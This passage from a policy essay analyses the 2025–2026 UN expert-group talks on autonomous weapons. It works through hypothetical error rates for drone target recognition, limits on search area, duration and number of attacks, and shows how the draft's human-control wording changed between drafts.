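| Expected mistaken attacks with a cap of two | 1.04 | 0.12 |
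| Expected mistaken attacks with a cap of one | 0.70 | 0.11 |

Cutting the area to a tenth cuts the expected harm to a tenth. A cap of one attack reduces expected harm by about 40 per cent in the larger area but hardly at all in the smaller one, where a second mistake is already unlikely. The cap does not make the first attack more accurate. If four launchers are still in the larger area, the software recognises each of them nine times out of ten, and the group finds its matches in random order, a group limited to one attack has about a 22 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle.

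These results assume that the mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that on one day in 50 the heat makes the software mistake every lookalike for a launcher, and that on other days it makes no mistakes. The average in the larger area is still 1.2 false matches a day, but now all 60 happen on the same day. A cap of one attack would then reduce the expected number of mistaken attacks from 1.2 a day to 0.02. A cap therefore helps most when a shared failure makes the software wrong about everything at once, a case the simple calculation leaves out.

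The density of lookalikes may also change during the search. If 54 more lorries drive into the smaller area, it contains 60 lookalikes and the expected number of false matches rises back to 1.2. The commander may therefore also need to close a road or choose a different hour.

The error rate is the least certain figure. If it comes from one mistake in 50 trials, the true rate could be as high as 9 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, which would mean about 5.5 false matches in the larger area. The 2 per cent may also apply to each pass rather than to the whole search. If so, and if the drones fly over every vehicle ten times with each pass a separate chance of error, the risk to each vehicle is about 18 per cent and the expected number of false matches is 11. A limit on duration therefore reduces how often the software can make a mistake, as well as keeping the commander's information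 fresh.

### Whether a judgement before launch is enough

The case for relying on limits instead of intervention is that people can judge an attack before it starts, and tight limits keep that judgement valid until the weapon strikes. If so, nobody needs to be able to intervene in between.

People judge attacks in advance, as they are legally expected to. Singapore's delegate said that the legal standard concerns anticipated effects and does not require perfect prediction. Gunners cannot recall a shell after firing it, but they usually know where it should land, whereas the commander with the drones knows only a range of possible strikes. A commander can judge that range if the strikes would have similar consequences, as when every vehicle in the area stands alone in a field. If one of the possible targets is a crane beside a school, knowing that the chance of a false match is 11 per cent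 is not enough to judge the attack.

It is harder to show that limits keep the judgement valid. Norway argued that a decision before activation may be enough in some cases but not all, because the law's duty of constant care requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan objected to draft wording that let people exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" that the attack would comply with the law. It distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander could satisfy the draft wording by making the determination in good faith, yet have no means of constraining the weapon afterwards.

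Ireland proposed that people should remain able to put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant control, which is impossible when an air-defence system has only seconds to respond. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, as meaning that people must be able to apply their judgement to the weapon at any point where the law requires one. On this reading, a ship's gun may fire without a person intervening in each shot, but a drone that circles for three hours needs either a way to receive new orders or a mission in which no new judgement is likely to be needed.

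Finland instead replied that software on board can abort an attack at any point in the authorised operation. This could be an advantage over a shell, but the software will react only to changes it was designed to recognise. The commander then has to judge in advance how reliably it recognises those changes, as well as targets.

Limits that keep the judgement valid do not necessarily remove the need for intervention. Attackers must still take feasible precautions, and a commander who launches without a workable, inexpensive radio link has given up a useful precaution. Even the United States, which rejects general time limits on weapons, proposed measures "to the extent feasible to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement". The argument is therefore convincing only when nobody can feasibly intervene and the limits leave little chance that anyone would need to.

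Attacks on people pose a different problem because a soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It mentions wounded, sick and surrendering combatants, and the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Clearing an area of civilians is one of the strongest limits on the environment in which a weapon is used, but it does not protect wounded or surrendering soldiers.

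Shells also kill people who have just surrendered, and a gunner several miles away may have no way of knowing about the surrender. But a weapon that uses a camera to select a person may have that person in view, hands raised, when it attacks. It would be strange to accept the gunner's excuse when the weapon's camera had captured the surrender and its software could not recognize it.

Designers might train software to recognise raised hands or a white flag. Sri Lanka's delegate told the group that machines cannot do the reasoning needed to identify a surrender. That prediction is too sweeping, but a state that relied on such software would have to show how often it works, including on injured people who give no signal. Until a state has shown this, limits on area and time cannot replace a person's judgement in attacks on people.

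Weapons aimed at vehicles do not avoid the problem completely, since a tank crew can surrender too. But the crew can climb out and move away. If the drone then destroys the empty tank, it has hit a military object and may have harmed nobody.

### What changed between December 2025 and September 2026

The GGE's provisions on human control changed more than its characterisation of these weapons did. According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair moved the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part of the December draft that restated existing law to the part with rules specific to these weapons. This displeased governments such as Australia and Israel, which regard control as a way to comply with the law and not as a separate obligation.

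The table shows what happened to the main provisions. Where an entry gives a date, it describes the draft on that day.

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure due regard for them | Deleted |
| Limits on an operation | Target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Number of engagements gone (1 September) |
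| Military objects only, within a defined perimeter | Included | Restriction to military objects gone before the session |
| Changes to mission parameters by the system | No significant change without human intervention | No material change unless a human makes or authorises it (3 September) |
| Deactivation | Timely, or by automatic means such as self-destruction | Timely deactivation or neutralisation (1 September) |
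| Manufacture and transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States to refrain, with narrow exceptions | Deleted (3 September) |

Israel wanted to reverse the order of "human judgment" and "control" because the original phrase suggested continuous human control of the weapon. Britain and Australia supported the change, while China, Pakistan and Sri Lanka preferred the original order. The United States had long opposed fixed formulas, including "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

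In the new word order, "human" describes only "judgement", not "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach it to both words. Pakistan warned that the new phrase could suggest that a machine controls itself. Portugal held that control must be inherently human, but Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that an armed force may need. A software boundary, for example, restrains a drone while nobody is watching. But a person has to choose the boundary, so the word order matters less than whether the text makes people responsible for setting the limits.

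Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the report. It cites the removal of references to ethics, design and development. Design and development matter for limits on use because engineers have to build many of those limits into the weapon. For example, a commander cannot cap the number of engagements if the software has no setting for it.

The adopted report also dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These were not in the December draft, but they appeared in the version the chair circulated in July 2026 and remained, with some added explanation, in the revision of 3 September. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said a week after the adoption that the report still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. That is a weaker requirement, because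 someone may understand in general how a weapon works without knowing whether it mistakes 2 per cent or 9 per cent of cranes for launchers, and they need that figure to choose a sensible search area.

Human Rights Watch adds that the report now refers only to humanitarian law instead of international law in general. The chair describes the standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is close to wording the United States had proposed. Norway understood the American proposal to include human rights law where that applies in war, so under the chair's wording the change is smaller than Human Rights Watch describes.

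The chair deleted some text to seek a compromise. The paragraph on manufacture and transfer was dropped because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties, according to a United Nations transcript. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss of that paragraph. Denmark welcomed the removal of the number of engagements from the text, but Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it to be restored, as did Portugal, Ireland and Egypt, according to the ICRC.

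The text before delegates on the last afternoon still included the rule on mission parameters. The rule does not specify how broad the parameters authorised by a human may be, as Türkiye's reading of it illustrates.

### Flexibility and the ICRC's further demands

Governments that want flexibility have a good argument against fixed numerical limits. If a weapon mistakes 2 per cent of lookalikes for targets, a search of 2 square kilometres in a town with 100 lookalikes per square kilometre would produce an expected 4 false matches. At the same error rate, a search of 200 square kilometres at sea, with one lookalike per 100 square kilometres, would produce 0.04. A treaty that capped the search area at 10 square kilometres would allow the town search and ban the sea search, even though the sea search would produce a hundredth as many expected false matches.

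China used a similar argument against listing scale, duration and area, and wanted the text to mention only types of target. It said compliance with the law is what counts and different battlefields need different measures. Israel wanted the measures to be practical examples for use "where appropriate", and Australia would not accept wording that required them in all circumstances. Russia wanted to leave the choice of measures to each state.

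The ICRC answered that the draft contained no thresholds, such as a maximum area or time. Two of the measures required only that users *can* limit or deactivate a weapon. The ICRC considers all the measures necessary and says they reflect what armed forces already do, although the details vary. This reply is strong, because the example of the town and the sea justifies letting commanders choose the area, but not letting them launch a weapon without choosing one. Sri Lanka also warned that armed forces could easily cite the operational context to lower the standard of control during a conflict. A rule could address this by requiring commanders to record the target types, area, duration and cap before each use, so that investigators could later ask why they chose them.

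The American position was closer to the ICRC's than the argument over wording suggests. The United States considered three measures always necessary, though feasibility would affect how thorough they were: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It found the word "can" too weak, because the law requires people to limit harm, not just to be able to. But it wanted deactivation only where feasible and once the weapon no longer served its military purpose. A drone still looking for launchers after three hours would be serving its purpose, so this condition would not require deactivating it, however old the commander's information was.

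The ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One would forbid states from developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Besides the danger to surrendering and wounded soldiers, the ICRC fears that police forces would adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. It also expects some of these weapons to reach armed groups and criminals. A News reported that the ICRC repeated this demand in November and also called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

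The second addition would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The drones in the example could still hunt rocket launchers, but not the ordinary lorries that bring them ammunition. An enemy might respond by moving more supplies in civilian vehicles, which would put other drivers at greater risk. However, a pilot could still look at a lorry, judge that it was carrying ammunition and attack it.
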